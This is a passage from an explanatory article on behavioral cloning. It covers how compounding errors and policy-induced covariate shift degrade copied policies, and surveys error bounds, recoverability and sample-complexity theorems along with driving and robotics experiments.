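# Compounding Errors and Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning

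## Behavioral cloning and how a copied policy leaves its training data

Behavioral cloning is a machine-learning method that trains a system to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. The expert, who may be a person or another program, performs a task while a computer logs the expert's observations and actions. A learning algorithm then fits a model that predicts the expert's action from the observation, and the model performs the task by taking the actions it predicts. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it doesn't require a numerical score for success or trial and error.

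Behavioral cloning is widely used. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes imitation as the dominant way to train planners for driverless cars, because it scales to large recordings of human driving. In robotics, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) presents models trained on 7,000 hours of robot data. Chatbot developers use the same method when they fine-tune a language model on example answers.

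The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is compounding error. A small mistake changes the situation the system faces next, and the recordings may not cover that new situation, so early mistakes cause later ones. A system can therefore match the expert almost perfectly on recorded data and still fail at the task. How fast the errors grow, and whether they end in a stall or a crash, also bears on the claim in AI safety that systems that imitate fail more safely than systems that pursue goals.

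### From recordings to a policy

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In lane keeping, the observation can be a camera image and the action a steering angle. A demonstration is one recording of the expert doing the task, as a sequence of observations (or states, in most of the theory) paired with actions. The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions in the task, so a thirty-second drive with ten steering commands a second has T = 300. A rollout is one run of a policy in which its own actions determine the states that follow.

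Behavioral cloning turns acting into ordinary prediction by splitting demonstrations into pairs of observations and actions. An hour of driving recorded at ten frames a second yields 36,000 pairs of image and steering angle, which the algorithm treats much like 36,000 labeled photographs. It adjusts the model until the predicted angles are close to the recorded ones. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a policy that outputs a single action minimizes a regression loss, such as the squared difference between the two angles, while a policy that outputs probabilities minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action, have specialized losses. In basic behavioral cloning, the loss does not account for the fact that one frame led to the next.

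Researchers usually keep some demonstrations out of training and measure the policy's average error on them. This held-out error is the standard check in supervised learning, and it works well for a photo classifier.

### One mistake in a lane

Suppose the expert always drives down the middle of a straight lane at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). The cloned policy, once in control, predicts a slightly wrong steering angle, which leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of the lane. The car then drifts to the right by about 35 centimeters every second.

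The next camera image shows the lane markings slightly shifted and rotated. No recording contains that view because the expert never drove there. The network still outputs a steering angle, but no training example shows what that angle should be. It may happen to steer the car back. If it steers straight ahead, as the expert did in the most similar images, the heading error remains, the offset reaches 70 centimeters after two seconds, and the view is even further from anything in the data. With 85 centimeters between the wheels and the line, the car leaves its lane in about two and a half seconds, even though each steering angle may have differed only slightly from the one the expert would have chosen.

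The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, point out that errors that vary randomly from moment to moment may only make a car weave slightly around the right path, whereas a steady bias to one side ends in a crash. The average error size over all frames can be the same in both cases.

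### Covariate shift that the policy causes

Statisticians call the inputs to a prediction covariates. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use, while the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits Shimodaira with introducing the concept in 2000. The lane-keeping car experiences covariate shift when it is 70 centimeters off center, because its camera now records views that were absent from training, but the right steering angle for those views has not changed.

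Covariate shift usually comes from outside the model. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in age or background, while the link between symptoms and disease is the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The model does not cause the change in lighting, and a better model would face the same change.

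In behavioral cloning, the policy itself causes the shift. Even if the road, weather and car match the recordings exactly, the inputs will change once the policy steers. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Their main example was a recommender system that alters its users' tastes. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call the imitation learning case "feedback-driven covariate shift".

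Ordinary supervised learning rests on the assumption that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed: every example comes from the same source, and none affects another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed what follows when a learned policy influences its own test inputs, including a worst case in which total error grows with the square of the horizon. Both halves of the assumption fail in a rollout. Each view depends on the previous steering command, and the source of the views is the policy under test rather than the expert. (Successive frames of the expert's own drive also depend on one another, but the learner has no hand in them.)

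Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) formalized the mismatch in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The expert distribution, d_E, is the distribution of states the expert visits, averaged over steps 1 to T. The learner distribution, d_π, is the same average for the states the trained policy π visits. If ℓ(s, π) is the policy's error in state s, cloning searches for the policy with the lowest average ℓ(s, π) over states drawn from d_E, but a good rollout requires a low average over states drawn from d_π.

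The second average is hard to minimize because d_π depends on π. Nobody can write down d_π in advance for a complicated system. The only way to sample from it is to run the policy, and each round of retraining changes it again. This also hampers the standard statistical remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Computing the weights requires samples from the new distribution, and no weighting helps with kinds of states that are missing from the data.

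*RoG-DAgger* (2026) measured covariate shift in SimLingo, a current driving model that works from camera images. Times to collision with other vehicles were much shorter in SimLingo's own simulated runs than in its training data.

### Held-out error and rollout performance

Held-out demonstrations come from the expert, so they sample d_E. A low error on them is evidence that the policy matches the expert near the middle of the lane, but they contain almost no information about how the policy behaves 70 centimeters to the right.

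In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) compared three lane-keeping policies at comma.ai, which develops driver-assistance software. One learned only from recordings of human driving. The other two learned from their own rollouts in simulators built from real driving video, where a second model supplied the actions that would lead back to good driving. The imitating policy had the lowest error on 1,500 held-out segments, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But when the team started each policy slightly off position in a separate simulator and checked whether it settled where a human driver would, the imitating policy passed 5 of 24 tests and each of the others passed all 24. Training on rollouts also exposed those two policies to varied steering responses and wind, so the states they visited may not account for the whole gap.

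Codevilla and colleagues had looked for the same gap across 45 driving models in the simulator CARLA. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between held-out steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when they added test data with deliberately disturbed steering, and to 0.77 when they also added images from two side-facing cameras. The models were the same each time, so the improvement must come from the test data. The data that helped showed views away from the expert's path, as we would expect from covariate shift.

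It is not the only cause, though. Codevilla and colleagues also examined two models with similar average errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. A large but brief error barely changes an average over hours of mostly uneventful driving. The choice of loss can also mislead. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that common training losses give more weight to distant points of a planned path than to near ones, and do not account for whether a car could physically follow it. Better error measures help only partly. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 models on longer and busier routes, and found that two measures Codevilla and colleagues had recommended correlated at just 0.22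 and 0.56 with a score that combines progress and traffic violations.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then ran 930 rollouts on a real robot arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, and in 96% of them the arm never left its rest position. The policy's training demonstrations began with a short wait before the human operator moved. A policy that copies the wait receives the same image again and is likely to wait again. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the operator always eventually moved. After Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, matched versions of the policy succeeded in 34 of 70 rollouts, up from 2 of 40.

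Some of the mismatch in such studies comes from the metric itself. In a robot chess experiment, *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) found that validation loss was lowest early in training, when the policy never succeeded, and more than doubled while success rose to 10%. Cowling saw a similar rise in loss for diffusion and flow-matching policies while the error of the actions they produced fell by up to 29%. The loss for these policies measures how well the network repairs an artificially corrupted action, so it can worsen while the actions improve.

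Other evidence suggests that held-out error can track a policy's success. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the driverless-car company Waymo, found that as a single architecture was trained with more computing power, both its prediction error and its number of failed thirty-second simulated drives fell. The report attributes earlier failures to find this link to comparisons between models that differed in architecture, size and loss. In Cowling's data, lower held-out action error was also associated with more success within each kind of policy. But the number of training demonstrations alone predicted success about as well, and the correlation vanished among policies trained on the same demonstrations. Held-out error therefore seems to be a fair sign that more data or computing power is helping, but a poor way to choose between two finished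 policies.

### Why more perfect driving may not help

Recording more expert driving can make a policy's first mistake rarer, but it may teach the policy nothing about avoiding a second. If the expert stays in the middle of the lane, the thousandth lap contains the same views as the first. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau pointed out that a person who keeps to the center never shows ALVINN, an early network that steered a van, how to get back there.

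*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that ten times more data did not solve the problem. In one simulated test, the researchers seized the steering for 0.3 seconds at a time, turned it 30 degrees and handed control back. The cloned policy failed to recover from the second disturbance and hit the guardrail, though this result comes from a single illustrated route. People wander within their lane and correct themselves, so their recordings include some small recoveries, whereas a program that tracks the center exactly supplies none. The range of states in the demonstrations is therefore what matters, and hours of recording are a poor measure of it. DAgger, an algorithm that asks the expert for the right action in states the learner has reached, is meant to fill in the missing states.

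### Three quantities behind a failed rollout

How much harm a cloned policy's mistakes do depends on three things, which held-out error lumps together or leaves out.

One is the per-step error, ε, which is how often the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over states the expert visits. Held-out demonstrations give a direct estimate of it. For continuous actions such as steering angles, which almost never match exactly, ε measures the size of the difference instead of its frequency.

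Another is how much worse the policy gets on unfamiliar states. A network that has learned the general relation between lane markings and steering may do nearly as well off center as in the center of the lane, while one that has memorized particular views may be wrong at every step once it is off center. Testing on held-out data cannot distinguish the two. How much the difference matters depends on how far the policy strays, which Spencer and colleagues measure as the ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If the learner reaches a state the expert never visits, the ratio is infinite and the recordings don't show what to do there.

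The last is the recoverability, u, which is the most extra cost that one wrong action can add over the rest of the task if the expert takes control immediately afterward. A small u means that mistakes are easy to repair. On a wide, empty road, the expert steers back within a second or two, so u is small. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong turn of the wheel can ruin the rest of the trip, so u is large. Ross and colleagues note that u does not grow with the horizon if the expert can return within a few steps to roughly the states it would have been in without the error.

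The definition of u assumes that the expert takes over after the mistake, but in a real rollout the policy remains in control. The learner may never undo an error that the expert could easily undo. With Cowling's motionless arm, for example, the operator could have ended the stall at any moment with one movement, but the policy kept waiting until the thirty seconds ran out.

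## Why the error bound grows with the square of task length

A cloned policy has more chances to make a mistake on a long task than on a short one, and each mistake can affect more of the remaining steps. Both effects grow in proportion to the task's length, so the error bound grows with its square. Ross and Bagnell proved this in a 2010 theorem, and much of the later theory either builds on it or tries to avoid the quadratic growth.

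The theorem covers tasks in which every step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each step a car spends outside its lane and 0 for the others. J(π) stands for the expected total cost of a rollout of policy π, so it lies between 0 and T. Suppose the expert's policy, π*, always takes the same action in the same state, and the clone, π̂, disagrees with it at rate ε, averaged over the expert distribution. Then

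J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

This holds for every cost function within those limits, even an unspecified one. A photo classifier with error rate ε makes Tε mistakes on average in T photographs, but in behavioral cloning the feedback between actions and states can multiply the damage by as much as T. Because ε counts outright disagreements, the theorem suits discrete choices such as left or right better than continuous ones such as steering angles, for which errors can grow exponentially.

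### Proving the bound

If the expert and the clone start a task in the same state and encounter the same random events, they take the same actions, pass through the same states and incur the same costs until the clone first chooses a different action from the expert.

Let ε_t be the probability that the clone would disagree with the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t. These probabilities average ε over the T steps, so they sum to Tε. The clone first disagrees at step t only if it is still on the expert's path and then chooses differently, which has probability at most ε_t. The probability that the clone ever leaves the expert's path is therefore at most Tε.

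The expert data contain no information about what happens after the clone's first mistake, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which the clone incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step and the expert would have incurred none. The chance of a mistake is at most Tε and at most T steps remain, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε.

The last step of the proof is loose, because a mistake in the middle of a task can spoil only the second half. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, the sum is ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) gives εT(T − 1)/2 because it counts only the steps after the mistake. Either way, doubling the task length roughly quadruples the result.

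### When any mistake is final

Suppose a walking robot has a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each step, and any mistake makes it fall and stay down. A fall is then an absorbing failure, a state from which the run cannot continue normally. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1 steps, counting the step on which it happens. Adding up these losses over all t gives an average of

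T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε.

At T = 100, the robot falls in 9.5% of runs and loses 4.9 steps on average. At T = 1,000, it falls in 63% of runs and loses 368 steps on average. The task is ten times longer, but the loss is 75 times larger. If the robot instead corrected each mistake immediately and lost only one step to it, the average loss would be 0.1 steps at T = 100 and 1 step at T = 1,000.

| Horizon T | Average steps lost if the robot undoes each mistake at once | Average steps lost if every mistake is final | Bound T²ε |
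|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

The per-step error is 0.001 throughout the table. At T = 1,000, a policy with that held-out error could lose either one step or more than a third of the run.

The last row shows where quadratic growth stops. A run cannot lose more than T steps, so the bound is informative only while T is below 1/ε, which is 1,000 here. In much longer tasks, the robot almost always falls, on average after about 1,000 steps, so each additional step in the task adds about one step to the loss.

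The growth rate also depends on how failure is scored. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) applies the same argument to tasks with a single reward for success. A failed run then counts as 1 instead of T, and the bound shrinks to Tε. In the walking example, 9.5% and 63% of runs fail, below the bounds of 10% and 100%. Robotics papers often report success rates, and by that measure failures grow at most in proportion to task length, even if the robot never recovers from a mistake.

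### Examples that reach the bound

No proof could replace T² with a slower-growing function of T, because some clones do lose that much. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which J(π̂) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. The formula fits a clone that goes wrong at the first step with probability εT and then incurs a loss of 1 at every step. The rest of the time, it matches the expert. An error rate of εT at one step out of T, with no errors elsewhere, averages to ε. If the expert's loss is zero, the clone's extra loss is exactly T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 steps, twice the loss of the robot whose mistakes could come at any time.

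Kääriäinen had found the same growth in sequence prediction in 2006. A program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate ε, but in use it has to work from its own previous output. As Ross and colleagues report the result, the expected number of mistakes in a sequence of length T can be

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

We get this formula if there are two possible outputs and the program continues from its last one. A slip makes the outputs wrong until another slip corrects them. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs and 284 in 1,000. In very long sequances about half the outputs are wrong, the same as with random guessing. Quadratic growth can occur just because each output builds on the last, without anything resembling a crash.

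Both examples assume a clone with a given error rate without showing that training would produce one. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that behavioral cloning matches the expert perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration.

The theorem describes a worst case, so T²ε poorly predicts the loss for any particular robot or car. In the table, it overstates the loss at T = 1,000 by a factor of a thousand if the robot corrects its mistakes immediately.

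### How recoverability changes the growth rate

The exact definition of recoverability, u, uses Q(s, a), the expected cost of the rest of the task if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert makes every later decision. Recoverability is the smallest number u for which

Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action, at every step and in every state the learner can reach. Ross and colleagues proved that if a policy π disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the states π itself visits, then

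J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. It starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then lets the learner make the first decision, then the first two, and so on. Because the expert still makes every later decision, each change raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the learner and expert disagree at that step. After T changes the learner makes every decision, and the increases add up to at most uTε.

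With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 1 if u = 1 and at most 10 if u = 10. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is about as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε, or 1,000.

According to *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), u stays small if an arbitrary action followed by k − 1 expert actions leads to the same distribution of states as k expert actions. A mistake then affects at most k steps, so u is at most k. Ross and colleagues consider gradual recovery. If the influence of the starting state fades exponentially at rate δ while the expert acts, u is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), which is about 10.5 at δ = 0.1, however long the task. For continuous actions, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) requires that Q rise by at most u for each unit by which the action differs from the expert's. A steering angle that is off by half a unit then raises Q by at most u/2.

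A small u is not enough to keep a clone's extra cost low, because the uTε bound requires a low error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and cloning does not ensure that. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which one state has zero cost and every other state has a cost of 1 per step. The expert takes one action to stay in the zero-cost state and would take a different action from any other state to return immediately. A single mistake therefore adds little cost if the expert takes over, and u = 1. But the expert never leaves the zero-cost state, so the recordings don't contain the action that leads back. A clone that takes the wrong action after its first mistake can stay outside for the rest of the run, and its extra cost can grow with T²ε.

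If the learner can recover from a mistake in k steps, DAgger can hold the extra cost to order kTε by querying the expert. If recovery is impossible, Spencer and colleagues find that every method can suffer a loss of order T²ε. According to *Of Moments and Matching*, when u (the extra cost of a single mistake) grows with T, even a learner that gets feedback in the states it visits can lose on the order of κT² from an error rate of κ in a single state. The remaining remedy is to make fewer mistakes, and the error rate must fall to about κ/T to bring the loss back to order κT.

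### Tasks with no fixed end

Some tasks, such as keeping a machine running, have no last step. Theorists usually handle them by discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved a discounted counterpart of Ross and Bagnell's theorem. If rewards lie between −R and R, and both policies always take the same action in the same state, the clone's total discounted reward falls short of the expert's by at most

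2Rε/(1 − γ)².

The proof gets one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from drift and the other from the effect of drift on return. A disagreement rate of ε can shift the distribution of visited states and actions by at most ε/(1 − γ), and that shift can reduce the return by at most 2R/(1 − γ) times its size.

For policies that choose actions at random, total variation distance replaces ε. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. Xu and colleagues also state a version with Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, which training with log loss reduces. If this divergence averages ε_KL over the expert's states, the shortfall is at most 2√2·R·√ε_KL/(1 − γ)².

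The paper uses an example with a single real decision to show that the square of the effective horizon is unavoidable. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of −1. The expert picks the good action 90% of the time and the clone 85%. For γ = 0.99, the clone's expected return is 9.9 below the expert's, almost exactly the 10 given by the total variation bound. The Kullback–Leibler bound gives about 295, although no two policies in this task can differ by more than 200. The example therefore supports the quadratic bound in terms of total variation, but not the paper's conclusion that the Kullback–Leibler bound, which has a square root, is tight.

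Letting the learner act during training can remove one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ). Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to visit states and take actions that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. This objective accounts for drift, and Xu and colleagues show that the shortfall then grows linearly with 1/(1 − γ). They caution that this does not make the method better overall.

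### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

Ross and Bagnell's theorem takes ε as given, but in practice ε depends on the number of demonstrations, N. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out this dependence for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|. In their setting, the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, so the learner has to learn the expert's action separately for each step.

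A clone that copies every recorded action can go wrong only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. If the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The state therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. Common states add little because the recordings almost always include them, and very rare states add little because the expert seldom meets them. Whatever p is, the product stays below 1/(2N), so ε is on average less than |S|/(2N). Putting this into the theorem gives a loss of order

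|S|T²/N.

Ten times as many demonstrations reduce this bound tenfold. But if the task is ten times as long, the developer needs a hundred times as many demonstrations to keep the same limit on the number of lost steps, or ten times as many to keep the same limit on the fraction of steps lost.

Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in every task by more than a constant factor. They built a family of tasks with a bad state that gives no reward and that the learner can never leave. In every other state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and draws the next state at random, while any other action leads to the bad state. One of these other states is common, and the remaining |S| − 2 each come up with probability 1/(N + 1), the value of p that maximizes p(1 − p)^N. At any given step, each of these rare states has about a 37% chance of being absent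 from all N demonstrations. The expert's action in each state is chosen at random in advance, so the demonstrations contain no information about the expert's actions in the missing states. A learner that reaches a missing state must guess, and with two possible actions it guesses wrong half the time.

The arithmetic here is the same as for the falling robot. With 50 states, two actions and about 8,800 demonstrations, the learner has about a 0.001 chance of making a fatal guess at each step. On average, it loses about 5 steps when T = 100 and about 370 when T = 1,000.

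Letting the learner query the expert during N practice runs does not improve the worst-case rate. A learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the bad state and learns nothing more in that run, so it learns the most by following the expert, which produces an ordinary demonstration. DAgger therefore has no advantage over cloning in these tasks. Interaction does help when mistakes are repairable, and *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* cites earlier results in which it needs far fewer samples if u is much smaller than T. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies the problem with a limit on u.

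The lower bound also relies on an expert whose action in one state gives no information about its action in another state, or in the same state at another step. A driver who steers by the same rule all day is easier to copy, because every second of a recording is evidence about that rule. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra) later re-examined the quadratic dependence with an analysis based on log loss.

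Knowing the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, also slows the growth. In the tasks with the bad state, this knowledge alone would be enough to identify the actions to avoid. Rajaraman and colleagues used it in an algorithm called Mimic-MD, which splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert exactly in every state that the first half covers. For the other states, it computes where each candidate policy would lead and picks the policy that best matches the second half on runs that pass through those states. Its loss is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/N. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is smaller than cloning's by a factor of 10 at T = 100 and about 32 at T = 1,000.

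*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains why knowing the dynamics reduces the error. If the learner doesn't know them, the chance that it has already made a mistake grows to about |S|t/N by step t, and adding this up over the run gives an error of about |S|T²/N. A learner that knows how its actions change the state can plan a way back to the states the expert visited. But with three or more states, every algorithm has an error of at least order T^(3/2)/N on some task, even if it knows the dynamics perfectly.

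## When longer tasks do not make cloning harder

The T² lower bound requires an expert that follows a different rule at every step. Real experts seldom do this, and most clones use one network for the whole task. For such policies, Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of demonstrations a clone needs may grow only in proportion to the task's length, or not at all.

Their theorem covers cloning with log loss. The loss for each recorded action is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to it, and training minimizes the sum over all steps and demonstrations. Suppose the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner picks its policy from a finite set Π that contains the expert's. The clone's regret is the expected total reward it loses compared with the expert. With probability at least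 1 − δ, N demonstrations keep the regret below

8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

The horizon T does not appear in this formula, so it matters only if it affects R or |Π|. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and its logarithm reflects how much evidence it takes to tell them apart. Doubling |Π| adds only 0.69 to the logarithm. A network with continuous weights has infinitely many possible settings, so theorists replace log|Π| with a measure of the effective size of the policy set. For simple policies built from d fixed features, this is roughly d.

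### Counting runs instead of steps

The log losses over a run sum to the negative log of the probability that the policy would take all of the expert's actions in that run. Transition probabilities are the same for all policies, so they do not affect the choice between them. Minimizing log loss therefore fits the distribution of whole runs. Standard statistical results then bound the distance between the clone's distribution and the expert's to order log|Π|/N, however long the runs are.

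We can see why T drops out in the simpler case where every candidate also takes a fixed action in each state. Let ρ be the chance that a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. The candidate matches all N demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN). The chance that any candidate this bad or worse matches all of them is therefore at most |Π|e^(−ρN). With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, a learner that picks any matching candidate will, with at least 95% probability, disagree with the expert in at most 1.7% of runs. The calculation is the same for runs of ten steps and ten thousand, because ρ is defined over a whole run.

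This guarantee also holds for the clone's own rollouts. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is ρ whichever one is in control. A rollout with a disagreement loses at most R, so the regret is at most Rρ. Covariate shift after the first disagreement cannot raise this bound, because the bound already includes a loss of R for every rollout with a disagreement.

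### Why the quadratic theorem is also true

Ross and Bagnell bound the loss by T²ε, and a standard result for supervised learning bounds ε at order log|Π|/N. Together they give a bound on the loss of order T²·log|Π|/N. Foster and colleagues point out that each of these two bounds is the best possible in some task, but under their assumptions, no single task makes both tight.

Suppose the clone is wrong at every step in one rare kind of run and right in all the others. Then ε can be as large as log|Π|/N, but only the rare runs incur loss, and the total is about Tε. Suppose instead that each bad run contains a single fatal mistake, which can come at any step. The loss can then approach T²ε, but the learner has T chances to detect the fault in every demonstration, so ε falls to about log|Π|/(NT). In both cases, the loss is of order T·log|Π|/N.

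The falling robot in the earlier table had a per-step error of 0.001 at every task length. If its developer had recorded the same number of demonstrations for longer tasks and trained one policy on all their steps, the per-step error would have fallen as the task got longer.

### Sparse or dense rewards, shared or separate policies

The reward determines whether the regret depends on T through R. A sparse reward, such as 1 for a completed delivery, keeps R fixed as T grows, while a dense reward of up to 1 per step makes R equal to T.

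|Π| can grow with T if the learner trains a separate policy for each step. In a task with 50 states and two actions, there are 2^50 policies that use the same rule at every step, and log|Π| is about 35. If the rule may change at each of 1,000 steps, there are 2^50,000 policies, and log|Π| is about 35,000. A single network can share its parameters across all steps, so log|Π| need not grow with T. According to Foster and colleagues, nearly all practical work on imitation learning uses shared parameters.

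With a sparse reward and shared parameters, the regret bound does not depend on T. It grows in proportion to T if either the reward is dense or each step has its own policy, and in proportion to T² if both are true. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their quadratic lower bound for the case where both are true, so the two papers' results are consistent. The hundredfold increase in demonstrations for a task ten times as long therefore applies only when the reward is dense and each step has its own policy. Keeping the same limit on regret takes ten times as many demonstrations if only one of these conditions holds, and no more than before if neither does.

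The theorem is more useful for predicting how regret grows than how large it is. A small network with 5,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has a log|Π| of up to about 110,000. With R = 1 and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound on regret is almost 900, although regret cannot exceed 1.

### Experts who act at random

People do not always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left half of the time, and a candidate policy does so 55% of the time. No single drive can rule this candidate out, because only the frequencies over many drives reveal the difference. Foster and colleagues show that regret then shrinks with the square root of N, at a rate of

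√(σ²·log|Π|/N),

plus a smaller term like the earlier bound. Halving the regret takes about four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for an expert who never varies. Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change the expected reward, and it is never larger than R².

With a sparse reward and shared parameters, the number of demonstrations needed to keep regret below a fixed limit still does not depend on T. With a dense reward, σ can be as large as T, and the number needed grows with T² even if the parameters are shared. No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. But if no single choice changes the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount, σ² grows only in proportion to T, and so does the number of demonstrations.

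### Whether asking the expert helps

Foster and colleagues also conclude that interactive imitation learning, in which the learner can query the expert about states it has reached, cannot improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm can have regret of order T/N, even though a single mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1.

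A simple example gives the same rate. Suppose two candidates differ only in a situation that arises in one run out of N and then lasts for the whole run. As with the rare states in Rajaraman and colleagues' tasks, N practice runs have a 37% chance of missing it, in which case the learner has to guess. A wrong guess adds T to the learner's loss whenever the situation arises.

The conclusion depends on how the expert's work is measured. Foster and colleagues count runs, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the individual states that the expert labels. Their bound for an interactive learner is lower than the one for cloning if a label given on request costs less than R/u times as much as a recorded one, where u is recoverability. Interaction can also help when each step has its own policy, and DAgger takes advantage of this when mistakes are easy to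 repair.

Longer tasks can make cloning much harder when the expert makes random mistakes that the clone should not copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where random noise replaces the expert's action with probability η at each step, but the clone is judged against the expert without noise. The number of demonstrations needed can then grow like (1 − η)^(−T). With η = 0.01, this factor is 2.7 at T = 100 and about 23,000 at T = 1,000. Only 0.004% of 1,000-step recordings are free of noise at that rate, and in the worst case the others contain no information about the later stages of a clean run. A learner that reaches those stages itself can ask the same noisy expert what to do there, and the number of practice runs it needs grows no faster than T².

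Sriraman and colleagues trained a small language model to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token (a small unit of text), and everything it wrote after its first error was random. The model learned nothing from this teacher through cloning or through two standard interactive methods. It reached perfect accuracy with two other interactive methods, both designed for noisy experts.

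### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure rewarded for walking right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They recorded an expert, which was a trained network, for 50 to 500 steps per run and trained clones on different numbers of runs. At every length, they scaled the rewards so that the expert earned no more than 1 on average. Walker2d clones had about the same regret at all lengths. In BeamRider, regret fell slightly as runs got longer, possibly because longer runs contain more recorded actions.

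These results fit the theorem but are weak evidence for it. Because of the scaling, constant regret means the loss in the original reward grew in proportion to T. We would expect the same from a walker that recovers quickly from its mistakes. The theorem also does not directly explain the Walker2d result, because the task has continuous actions. A clone almost never repeats the expert's action exactly, so the argument about the first disagreement does not apply. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with T. Clones trained on squared error also did about as well on Walker2d as those trained on log loss.

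Regret did rise with T in two other tasks. In one, a small language model had to close a series of nested brackets in the right order. Longer series require a more complex policy, so T affects regret through |Π|. The researchers' rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, also rose with T. The other task was a simple driving game in which a collision ended any chance of reaching the goal. There, both regret and complexity rose only slightly.

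### Experts that the clone cannot copy

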